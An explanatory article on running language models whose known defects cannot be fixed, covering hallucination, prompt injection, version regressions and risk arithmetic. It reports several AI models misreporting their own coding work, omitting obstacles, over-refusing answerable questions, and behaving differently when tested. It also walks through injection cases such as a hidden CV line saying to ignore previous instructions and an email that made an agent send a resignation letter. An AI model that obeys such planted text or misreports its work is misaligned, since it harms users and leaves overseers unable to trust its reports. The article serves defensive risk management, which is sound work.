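# Operating AI systems with known defects that cannot be fixed

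## What is a known defect that cannot be fixed?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It gains this ability by being trained on a very large amount of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do many products that summarise documents, answer customers or write software. An agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can also take actions such as changing a database record or issuing a refund.

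Such a product usually involves two kinds of organisation. The vendor trains the model and controls its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The deployer uses the model, in a bank or a hospital for instance, and is responsible for the results. Most deployers pay for access over the internet and never have the weights, so they can change the instructions they send and the software around the model, but not the model itself.

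Language models have faults that their vendors publicly acknowledge. They present false statements as fact (hallucination) and sometimes follow instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page or email (prompt injection). Vendors have made both faults rarer but have not eliminated either, and organisations use the models anyway. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), current techniques lower failure rates, but even leading agents remain unreliable enough to pose risks and to hold back deployment in many settings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 80,000 people by Anthropic, the vendor of Claude, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

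*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that each organisation take on the risk-management tasks for which it has the information and the capability to act. For a fault inside a model, these are split between two companies. The vendor can alter the model, while the deployer knows how much harm a wrong answer does in its own business.

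### Defects in a system whose answers vary

Software engineers' established definitions of a defect fit language models badly. The standard testing glossary, which the testing company imbus reproduces, defines a defect as an imperfection in a work product "where it does not meet its requirements or specifications". An older project-management standard, in the version that Squoring quotes, adds that the faulty component "needs to be either repaired or replaced". But nobody has written a specification that establishes which replies would be wrong for every possible customer letter, and a deployer often cannot repair or replace the faulty part.

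A looser definition works better. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared system for reporting AI faults, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It distinguishes a flaw from an incident, which is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation, so a flaw can be recorded before it has hurt anyone.

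A defect is harder to deal with when the same input can produce a good answer today and a bad one tomorrow. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their test tasks five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They switched off the deliberate randomness in word choice where the vendor allowed it, but results still differed from run to run. They scored the consistency of each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task, and averaged the scores over all tasks. A task that succeeds every time or fails every time scores 1, while four successes in five score 0.36 and three in five score 0.04. The averages were low for all the models, including the newest.

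One bad answer is therefore weak evidence of a defect. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that a test can pass once and fail the next time with nothing changed, which leaves developers unsure whether they have found a defect or an accident of sampling. Small samples can also mislead. In an example from *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), one system's average success rate is 0.36 over ten runs and 0.54 over a hundred. That paper recommends treating each output as a draw from a random process and judging the whole distribution. *CASPER* (2026), which is about retesting systems after a change, takes up an earlier proposal to track failures by "slice", a group of related cases on which the model should do uniformly well or uniformly badly.

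A known defect is an identified class of failure, with triggers that make it more likely and a rate at which it occurs under stated conditions. A report that the assistant misquoted a customer's deductible on Tuesday describes only one wrong answer. A deployer can plan around a defect, such as the assistant quoting the old deductible in about 3% of replies when a customer has amended a policy more than once.

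A defect's measured rate depends a good deal on the stated conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two different figures for prompt injection through third-party content. In OpenAI's automated tests, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks and counted up to 15 attempts per scenario. The estimated chance that at least one attempt succeeded was 8.5%, against 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Repetition explains part of the gap between the two tests. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.9979¹⁵, or about 3.1%. The rest presumably comes from the different choice of attacks.

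Failure rates measured in tests also do not carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI measures hallucination on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and expects the error rate there to be much higher than in normal traffic. It also cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would still pass 300 independent tests in a row about one time in twenty.

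Two defects that cause failures equally often can pose different problems. Rabanser and colleagues contrast an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks with one that fails at random. A deployer can withhold those tasks from the predictable agent, but has reason to doubt every output from the other. They measure risk by multiplying how often an agent breaks a rule by how much harm follows. In their simulated customer-service work, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. High-severity violations were rare, but a single one can do more harm than many minor ones.

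### Four meanings of "cannot be fixed"

A known defect may be unfixable for any of four reasons: no one knows how to fix it, a fix would cause another problem, the company that could fix it has other priorities, or the deployer has made commitments that prevent a fix. The chance of a repair depends on the reason.

Some defects cannot be fixed because nobody knows how, and prompt injection is the clearest case. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes software-security guidance, described it as an "unresolved problem" within generative AI architecture (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). A model takes in the deployer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and no one has found a way to make it always treat the email purely as data. The drop from 27.0% to 8.5% in Gray Swan's test is a large improvement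 but not a fix, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once.

In other cases, engineers know a remedy, but it makes something else worse. A model that declines to answer when evidence is missing will invent less, but it may also decline questions it could have answered. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) measured this in a small test of 50 items. A written instruction to abstain cut invented answers to zero in two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both then declined 10% of the answerable items. Training can cause far more refusals. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that a search agent trained from scratch with a reward of only 0.05 for refusing went on to refuse 99.9% of the time.

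The size of this trade-off depends on the method, and methods are improving. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), a standard training method led a small model to abstain on every training question, while a new method under the same settings reached a 21% success rate with 58% abstention. OpenAI reports progress on a related trade-off, saying that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refuses fewer harmless ones. A fix that reduces performance too much in one model may be acceptable in the next, so any claim that a defect is unfixable because of this trade-off should include a date.

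A defect can also persist because only the vendor can fix it and the vendor has not done so. In 2025 the security company FireTail tested several chatbots with "ASCII smuggling", which hides commands in text using invisible Unicode characters. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok were vulnerable but ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack, which suggests that a defence was possible. Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning the manipulation of people, and that a change would not make users less prone to it. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025), lists the refusal as increasing the risk to users. A company building a product on Gemini could strip invisible characters from text before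 passing it on, but could not change how Gemini handled them.

A deployer can be in this position even if the vendor has not refused to fix the defect. Zorz (2026), in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, reported on 29 October 2026 that flaws in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, let one file read a developer's whole disk. Both tools were still unpatched that day. These flaws are in the software around the model and can be fixed by ordinary engineering, but the deployer has to manage without a fix until the vendor ships one.

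Finally, a repair may exist that the deployer is not free to adopt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a reference page for developers, describes snapshots that "lock in a specific version" so that behaviour stays consistent. A company that has spent months validating one version, or has promised it to a client by contract, has good reason to use a snapshot, but doing so also keeps out improvements. If a contract still bound a company to GPT-5.6 Sol in the autumn of 2026, its exposure on Gray Swan's test would be the 27.0% rather than the 8.5%. Switching is also risky because Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models did not reliably behave more consistently than older ones. The company would have to repeat its validation to find out whether the new version did.

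These situations can overlap. No complete fix exists for prompt injection, and the company with that contract can't apply the partial fix until the contract changes.

### Responding to the risk

A deployer that cannot remove a defect can still choose how to handle the risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists four responses in its guidance on AI: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting the risk.

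Avoiding a risk means giving up the activity that creates it. An insurer, for example, might keep its assistant from writing letters about refused claims. Mitigating, or reducing, a risk means keeping the activity but making errors rarer or less harmful, for example by checking every sum of money in a letter against the customer's file. Engineers call such a measure a compensating control when it sits outside the faulty part and makes up for a repair that nobody can carry out. Transferring a risk shifts the financial loss to another party, with insurance and warranties as NIST's examples, but the customer still receives the wrong letter. Accepting a risk means operating with it as it stands, which should be a recorded decision by a named person with the authority to make it.

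Residual risk is the risk that remains after all measures have taken effect. NIST's framework, as quoted by the legal publisher Mondaq, defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". By that definition, it must include both the defects that the deployer left alone and the errors that its controls miss. Accepting the residual risk determines who is responsible for it but does not reduce it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the usual sequence in safety engineering: identify the hazards, then assess, control and monitor the risk, set an acceptable level and document the result. A deployer needs an estimate of the size of a residual risk before accepting it.

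### An insurer's letters

A hypothetical insurer illustrates how such an estimate works. Its assistant, built on a vendor's language model, drafts 10,000 replies to customers each month. Two per cent of these, or 200 a month, contain a material error, meaning one that could cost a customer money or mislead them about their cover. A wrong deductible or an invented deadline for filing a claim counts as material, but a clumsy sentence does not. The vendor acknowledges that the model sometimes makes up such details, and the insurer cannot retrain it.

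In practice the insurer would know the 2% rate only roughly. If its staff checked 500 drafts and found ten with material errors, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.1% to 3.6%, or 110 to 360 drafts a month. The monthly count would also vary even if the rate stayed constant. With a true rate of exactly 2% and independent errors, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14 drafts, so most months would have between 172 and 228 drafts with material errors.

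The number of these errors that reach customers depends on how drafts are checked before they are sent. If the insurer sends every draft automatically, all 200 errors reach customers. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish systems in which a person approves the output before it takes effect from systems in which the output is the final action. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when acting without approval.

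If an insurer checks its drafted letters before sending them, the number of bad letters that go out is the number drafted, times the error rate, times the share of errors that each check misses. A check's catch rate is the share of errors it detects and corrects. If 200 letters a month contain errors, a check with a catch rate of 50% would leave 100, and a second that caught half of those would leave 50. This calculation is correct only if the second catch rate applies to the errors that get past the first check. If the first check is an automatic comparison, the errors it misses may well be the most plausible-looking ones, and a tired clerk doing the second check could miss those too. An insurer that measured each check separately, on a fresh batch of drafts, might then expect 50 bad letters a month and send out considerably more.

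## Why do some faults of language models persist from version to version?

Vendors release new versions of their models several times a year, and each usually fails less often than the last, but prompt injection and hallucination have appeared in every generation so far. Prompt injection persists because of how language models take in text, while hallucination has more to do with what models learn from and how developers grade them. Retraining can also cause failures that the previous version did not have, so a deployer cannot assume that an update only removes defects.

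### How hidden text becomes an instruction

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example of prompt injection. A recruiter's software instructs a language model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then adds the text of a candidate's CV. One candidate has hidden a sentence in the file, perhaps in white letters on a white page, that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A person reading the page would miss the sentence, but the software extracts all the text and joins it to the recruiter's instruction, so the model receives two conflicting instructions in one passage. If the output follows the candidate's instruction, the candidate gets an interview without access to the recruiter's system.

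Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker only writes something that the model will process later. In a direct injection, the person typing to the model tries to override the deployer's instructions.

The attack resembles SQL injection, which has been a problem for websites for nearly 30 years. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website looks up applicants by pasting whatever a visitor types into the command `SELECT * FROM applicants WHERE name = '...'`. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every applicant's record.

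Programmers can remove this weakness completely with a parameterised query. The program first sends the database a command with a blank where the name belongs, and the database interprets the command. The program then sends the name separately, and the database treats it only as a value to look up, so nothing a visitor types can change the command.

Language models have no equivalent of that separation. A model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's hidden sentence are both tokens, and both affect the prediction through the same calculation. Developers can mark where the CV begins and ends, and vendors can train the model to disregard instructions between the marks. But the marks are tokens too, and training on examples gives the model only a tendency to disregard those instructions. It may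 still follow one, whereas a database enforces the separation on every input.

Filtering the text beforehand has a similar limit. Software can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but David C points out that an attacker can rephrase it in endless ways.

Another difficulty is that useful work often requires a model to act on requests in the text it reads. An insurer's assistant must act when a customer writes to ask for a change of address, but not when the customer asks for another customer's file. Only the business context determines which request is legitimate. A strict rule against acting on requests in documents would make the assistant safer but of little use for handling letters.

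David C compares prompt injection to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". David C advises organisations to make attacks less likely and less harmful, and to reconsider using a model for a task if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. This argument rests on how current models work and does not prove that a repair is impossible. David C writes only that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

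### OpenAI's admission

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the company's own product, describing prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. The agent may come across hostile text on any web page or in any email, and may have the user's own access when it does.

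OpenAI made the statement while announcing an improvement. It had built an automated attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The attacker drafts a hidden instruction and sends it to a simulator, which predicts the browser agent's response. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to revise the draft, often several times. Outsiders do not see that reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over them.

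In one attack found this way, an email in the user's inbox contained hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter instead. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent on such attacks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the updated agent notices the hidden instructions and asks the user what to do.

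This cycle makes the agent resistant to the attacks that OpenAI has found and, to some extent, to similar ones, but it cannot rule out others. OpenAI says that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees, which hold for every input, "challenging".

The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with web scams misleading, because scams exploit human inattention and trust, which training can improve, while prompt injection exploits a technical weakness that only the vendor can address. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, who thinks automated attack-hunting catches obvious failures but does not "change the underlying dynamic". These critics dispute who should bear the risk and whether agents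 are worth it, but not OpenAI's forecast that the problem will last, and deployers need that forecast for planning.

### How far injection rates have fallen

A defect can become much rarer without ever disappearing. In OpenAI's automated tests of indirect injection, the failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, the September 2026 version. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override instructions. OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them.

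The improvement was smaller in Gray Swan's outside test, where the attacks' estimated success rate over 15 attempts fell by a factor of about three, to 8.5%. The attacks were meant to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or move money without permission. The test covered agents that were coding, using software tools or operating a computer through its screen.

One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and then tested it internally with GPT-Red. The internal test may therefore favour the defences Astra learned in training. Gray Swan's attacks came from competitions in which people try to hijack agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Gray Swan, three vendors and two government institutes, describe a large public competition on indirect injection.

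Any such rate also depends on the attacker's skill. On scenarios from the competition of Dziemian and colleagues, GPT-Red successfully attacked the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, while human testers did so in only 13%, according to OpenAI. A vendor relying only on human testers would have thought the model far safer than it was. The attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark date from April 2026 or earlier, months before Astra's release, so attackers presumably designed them against other models. The 8.5% rate measures how well Astra resists existing attacks, and an attacker who studied Astra itself might succeed more often.

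Other vendors' models have also improved. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model from June 2026, reports the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, although Anthropic considered the model broadly comparable to its predecessors on malicious attacks against agents overall. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, highlights a test from the card in which attackers adapted their methods against a coding agent, with 200 attempts per scenario. They succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

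These rates vary with how an attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly through chat but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content. An organisation whose assistant reads strangers' emails should therefore not be reassured by a low failure rate for direct attacks.

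Models may also perform better in tests than in ordinary use. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, which makes testing before release less reliable. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Neither source shows that this awareness distorts injection tests, but a model that behaves more carefully when tested would make any measured decline look larger than it is.

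### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so the success rate of a single attempt says little about the danger over a month. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

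1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table applies this formula to the two failure rates from OpenAI's internal tests.

| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success if *p* = 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Chance of at least one success if *p* = 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 43.8% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 97.9% | 19.0% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 87.8% |

An attacker would need about 18 attempts for an even chance of success against the older model and about 330 against the newer one. That is a real gain if each attempt takes effort or risks discovery, but it helps much less if the attacker can send a thousand emails with little effort or risk.

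Real attempts are not independent, though, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. The formula therefore overstates the danger when *p* is an average. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are immune to injection and each attempt on the other half succeeds 20% of the time. The average success rate is 10%, so the formula gives a 79% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The actual chance for a randomly chosen task is half of 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 48%, and more attempts could never raise it above 50%.

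This effect appears in Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat. When the model operated a computer through its screen without additional safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79% by the eighth attempt and nearly 100% by the 200th. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. An average over the two settings would have hidden the model's high vulnerability in one and its apparent security in the other.

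Attackers also learn from their failures, so the formula can understate the danger. OpenAI's automated attacker improves its drafts by studying how the agent responded to earlier ones, and a person can do something similar by watching which emails get a reaction. Persistence can also help with jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to break its own rules. VentureBeat cites tests by the company Promptfoo in which the success rate of jailbreaks against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in conversations of several turns.

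Once someone finds wording that makes an attack work, others can copy it into thousands of documents and send them to every company that uses the same version of the model. Two insurers that share a vendor may therefore suffer the same attack in the same week, even if each estimated its risk separately.

For these reasons, a deployer should be wary of calculating its long-run risk from the success rate of single attempts. A test in which an attacker who can adapt makes repeated attempts on the deployer's own tasks measures that risk more directly.

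### Why models state falsehoods as fact

Hallucination can occur without an attacker because it starts with how a model learns from text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that occur millions of times in the training material, so a model can learn them almost perfectly. A little-known person's birthday follows no pattern, and the material may mention it once or not at all. Yet the words "was born on" nearly always come before a date, so a model trained to continue text will produce a plausible date whether or not the material contained the right one. Similarly, an insurer's assistant can state a plausible amount for a customer's deductible when the correct amount is missing from the text it has received.

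Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but the usual grading discourages it. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores lower than "I don't know", and it scores higher whenever it is correct. On a hundred questions where a model's best guess is right 30% of the time, a model that always guesses scores 30 and makes 70 false statements, while a model that always answers "I don't know" scores zero. Developers who select models by such scores, or use them as rewards in training, will favour the model that guesses.

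If a test deducts *c* points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a one-point penalty, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a three-point penalty, only when it is more than 75% likely. On the hundred questions above, a one-point penalty would give the guessing model a score of −40.

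The right reward for refusing is hard to find in practice. The search agent that came to refuse almost everything when refusing earned a reward of 0.05 should, in theory, still have answered whenever its chance of success was above 5%. Perhaps an agent trained from scratch succeeds so rarely at first that it gets more reward by refusing. It then stops trying and never becomes good enough to get more reward by answering.

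Whether hallucination is inevitable depends on the model's task. A model that must answer every question will get some wrong, because no training material contains every fact. A model that may decline can avoid all false answers, if only by declining every question. It is harder to decline only when the answer would have been wrong, and a model with imperfect information about its own errors will sometimes fail to do so. Calling hallucination inevitable therefore describes the problem poorly for many business tasks. In the insurer's case, the correct deductible is in the customer's file, so software can supply it to the model or compare it with the draft, and the insurer does not depend on what the model learned in training.

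Recent measurements also show hallucination declining. OpenAI tests new models on conversations in which users flagged an error, and records whether the model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at settings that allow little time for reasoning.

Models also misreport their own work less often than they used to. In tests that OpenAI designed to provoke such false statements, Astra misrepresented its coding work a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, for example by claiming to have run a check when it hadn't. When the search tool was unavailable, Astra failed to mention this in its final message a tenth as often as Sol. Digital Applied reports that among Anthropic's models, dishonest summaries of coding work fell from 65.2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% for Fable 5.

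But the decline has not been steady. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, as Mowshowitz notes. A company that relaxed its checks on an agent's reports after the September release would have had reason to restore them in November.

### Updates that break correct answers

A negative flip is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The change in a model's accuracy is the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips, so accuracy can rise even when the new version makes many new errors.

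The insurer from the previous section would face this problem if it switched to a version with a material error rate of 1.5% instead of 2%. Over 10,000 letters, bad drafts would fall from 200 to 150. If the old version had also got all 150 wrong, there would be no negative flips. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, about 147 of the 9,800 letters that used to be correct (1.5%) would now be wrong. The insurer would have fewer errors, but almost all of them would be new. If its clerks had learned to double-check policies with several amendments, their experience might not help with the new errors.

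Negative flips, in which a new version gets wrong what the old one got right, occur because a model uses the same weights for many behaviours. The same weights help it write letters about deductibles, refuse dangerous requests and resist hidden instructions. Training that improves one of these changes weights that the others depend on. An engineer can repair one line of ordinary code and leave the next alone, but has no comparably exact way to change one behaviour of a language model.

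Vendors' own tests show that a new version can improve in some respects and get worse in others. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and refused malicious coding requests much more reliably, but it also refused more legitimate ones. GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in most of the respects that OpenAI measured, but it was less likely to reveal wrongdoing in its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI saw resistance to jailbreaks decline with GPT-6.2 and responded by adjusting both models' refusals of high-risk requests, a further change in behaviour that a deployer would need to test.

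An update can also cause failures through the deployer's own instructions. A company usually writes these by trial and error, adding a sentence whenever the model does something unwanted, so they suit the behavior of one version. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes advice that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable and that removing some may improve results. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to the version released in November 2026, lists several differences from earlier models. It covers problems such as agents that stop before the work is done and coding agents that repeat existing code instead of merging it. A company that changed only the version could meet these problems in a product that had worked the day before.

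Some repairs never reach the deployer. In the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic describes issues that it largely dealt with by changing the standing instructions of claude.ai, its own chat service, while it worked on a training fix for future models. A company that buys access to the model and writes its own instructions would not receive that change automatically, so it could still have a defect that claude.ai users no longer encounter.

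A deployer can look for negative flips by running both versions on the same past cases and comparing the results case by case. Since answers vary from run to run, the deployer should run each case several times on each version.

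## What has software engineering learned about leaving faults in place?

Companies shipped software with known faults long before language models existed, and engineers have studied when it makes sense to leave a fault alone. They distinguish a fault, which is a mistake in a program's code, from a failure, which is when the program does something wrong for a user. A fault can remain in a program for decades without causing a failure. Whether to repair it depends on how often it would cause failures, how much harm they would do, and what the repair might break.

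### Most faults rarely cause a failure

In a classic study published in 1984, Edward Adams of IBM traced each failure reported over several years in nine of the company's most widely used software products to its origin. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reprints the results, which group faults by the average time a user would run the product before a particular fault caused a failure. The table gives the averages for the nine products.

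| Years of use before one such fault causes a failure | Share of all faults | Share of the failures a typical user would see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column is calculated from the first two. Dividing a group's share of the faults by its number of years gives its relative contribution to failures. This is 33.4 / 5,000 = 0.0067 for the rarest group and 0.4 / 1.58 = 0.253 for the most frequent. The contributions of all eight groups add up to 0.844, so the rarest group accounts for 0.8% of failures and the most frequent for 30%.

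Repairing the two rarest groups would therefore take 61.6% of all the fixes and prevent only 2.9% of the failures, while repairing the two most frequent groups would take 1.4% of the fixes and prevent 53.7%. The pattern was similar across products, with the rarest group making up between 31.2% and 34.3% of the faults in each. *Software reliability* reports a separate experiment that ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs and also found that failure rates differed widely between errors.

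Over ten years, a customer had about a 0.2% chance of encountering any particular fault from the rarest group. IBM heard about such faults because it had many customers. If a thousand customers each run a product for five years, their combined 5,000 years of use are enough for one of these faults to cause one failure on average. So a vendor can receive a genuine report of a fault that almost none of its other customers will notice.

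Adams used these figures to compare preventive service, in which a customer installs every available fix before the fault causes trouble, with corrective service, in which the customer waits for a failure before installing the fix. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive service comes from removing a small number of faults that cause frequent failures and that users find early in a product's life. For most faults found after some hundreds of months of use, the typical customer would do better to wait, because fixes take work to install and can contain errors of their own.

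Cobb and Mills drew a different lesson from the same data. They argue that software failures are avoidable and that programs should be written so rigorously that few faults get in. They also recommend testing software on a random sample of the tasks people use it for, because the faults that cause failures most often then tend to show up first. They calculate that this is 21 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures as designing tests to reach every part of the code.

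### Repairs that add faults

A fix can leave the fault in place or introduce a new one. The software-measurement specialist Capers Jones, quoted in the blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), estimated that about 7% of repairs contain a new defect, and that the figure has passed 20% in very complex and poorly structured programs.

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were wrong and affected users. Fixes for concurrency bugs, which arise when operations running at the same time interfere with each other, were wrong most often, at 39%. Unfamiliarity with the code seems to have contributed, since 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never touched the relevant files before.

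These error rates and Adams's table suggest when a repair causes more failures than it prevents. Suppose a fault causes *r* failures a year, and a fix removes it but has a probability *q* of adding a new fault that causes *s* failures a year. The fix reduces failures on average only if *r* is greater than *q* × *s*. If new faults are as varied as those in Adams's table, the average new fault causes a failure every 118 years. At Jones's 7%, each fix then adds an average of about one failure every 1,700 years. A fault in the rarest group causes one failure every 5,000 years, so fixing it would add about three times as many failures as it removed. At 20%, fixing a fault in either of the two rarest groups, which contain more than 60% of all faults, would increase failures on average.

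This calculation ignores differences in how harmful failures are. A fault that could bring down an aircraft once in 5,000 years is worth repairing, with enough testing to make *q* very small. The calculation also assumes that failures happen by chance in ordinary use, but an attacker who learns of a rare fault can trigger it whenever that is useful.

### Bugs that AI finds faster than vendors can fix them

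AI models have recently made such attacks easier to prepare and have given vendors many more faults to decide about. *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, describes a meeting at Microsoft in May 2026. The company was using Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations. In April, the model had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. It had also found hundreds more in those two categories across several other popular products, most of them still unpatched. A manager told the engineers that the rest of the world would have caught up by the end of May.

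Microsoft planned to fix the critical bugs in SharePoint first, then the important ones, then about 300 of moderate severity. Its internal documents did not mention low-severity bugs. This order follows the same reasoning as Adams's advice, but ranks bugs by severity instead of frequency. However, Mythos can also combine several minor bugs into one serious attack. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic and former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, told Dudley and Burke that four low-level flaws chained together can be as serious as one high-severity flaw, and that Microsoft may therefore be underestimating its risk. Microsoft replied that its assessments have long taken chaining into account. Dudley and Burke could not establish whether attackers had exploited any particular bug that Mythos found.

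The backlog extends beyond Microsoft. The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that vendors had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities from Anthropic's wider bug-hunting programme, though he also complained that Anthropic had released too little detail for outsiders to interpret the data. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a week in which the security company, working with OpenAI, found hundreds of bugs in open-source software. The company proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 reports across 19 projects. Maintainers of such projects must also separate real vulnerabilities from plausible false alarms.

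AI can write fixes as well as find bugs, but the quality of those fixes is in dispute. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, each of which needed changes in several places. Each model made 540 attempts per vulnerability. The company discarded 400 of the 6,480 patches because the model had looked for the official fix, and classified the rest:

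- 26.0% fixed the vulnerability and did no other damage.
- 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left it open, introduced a new vulnerability, or did both.

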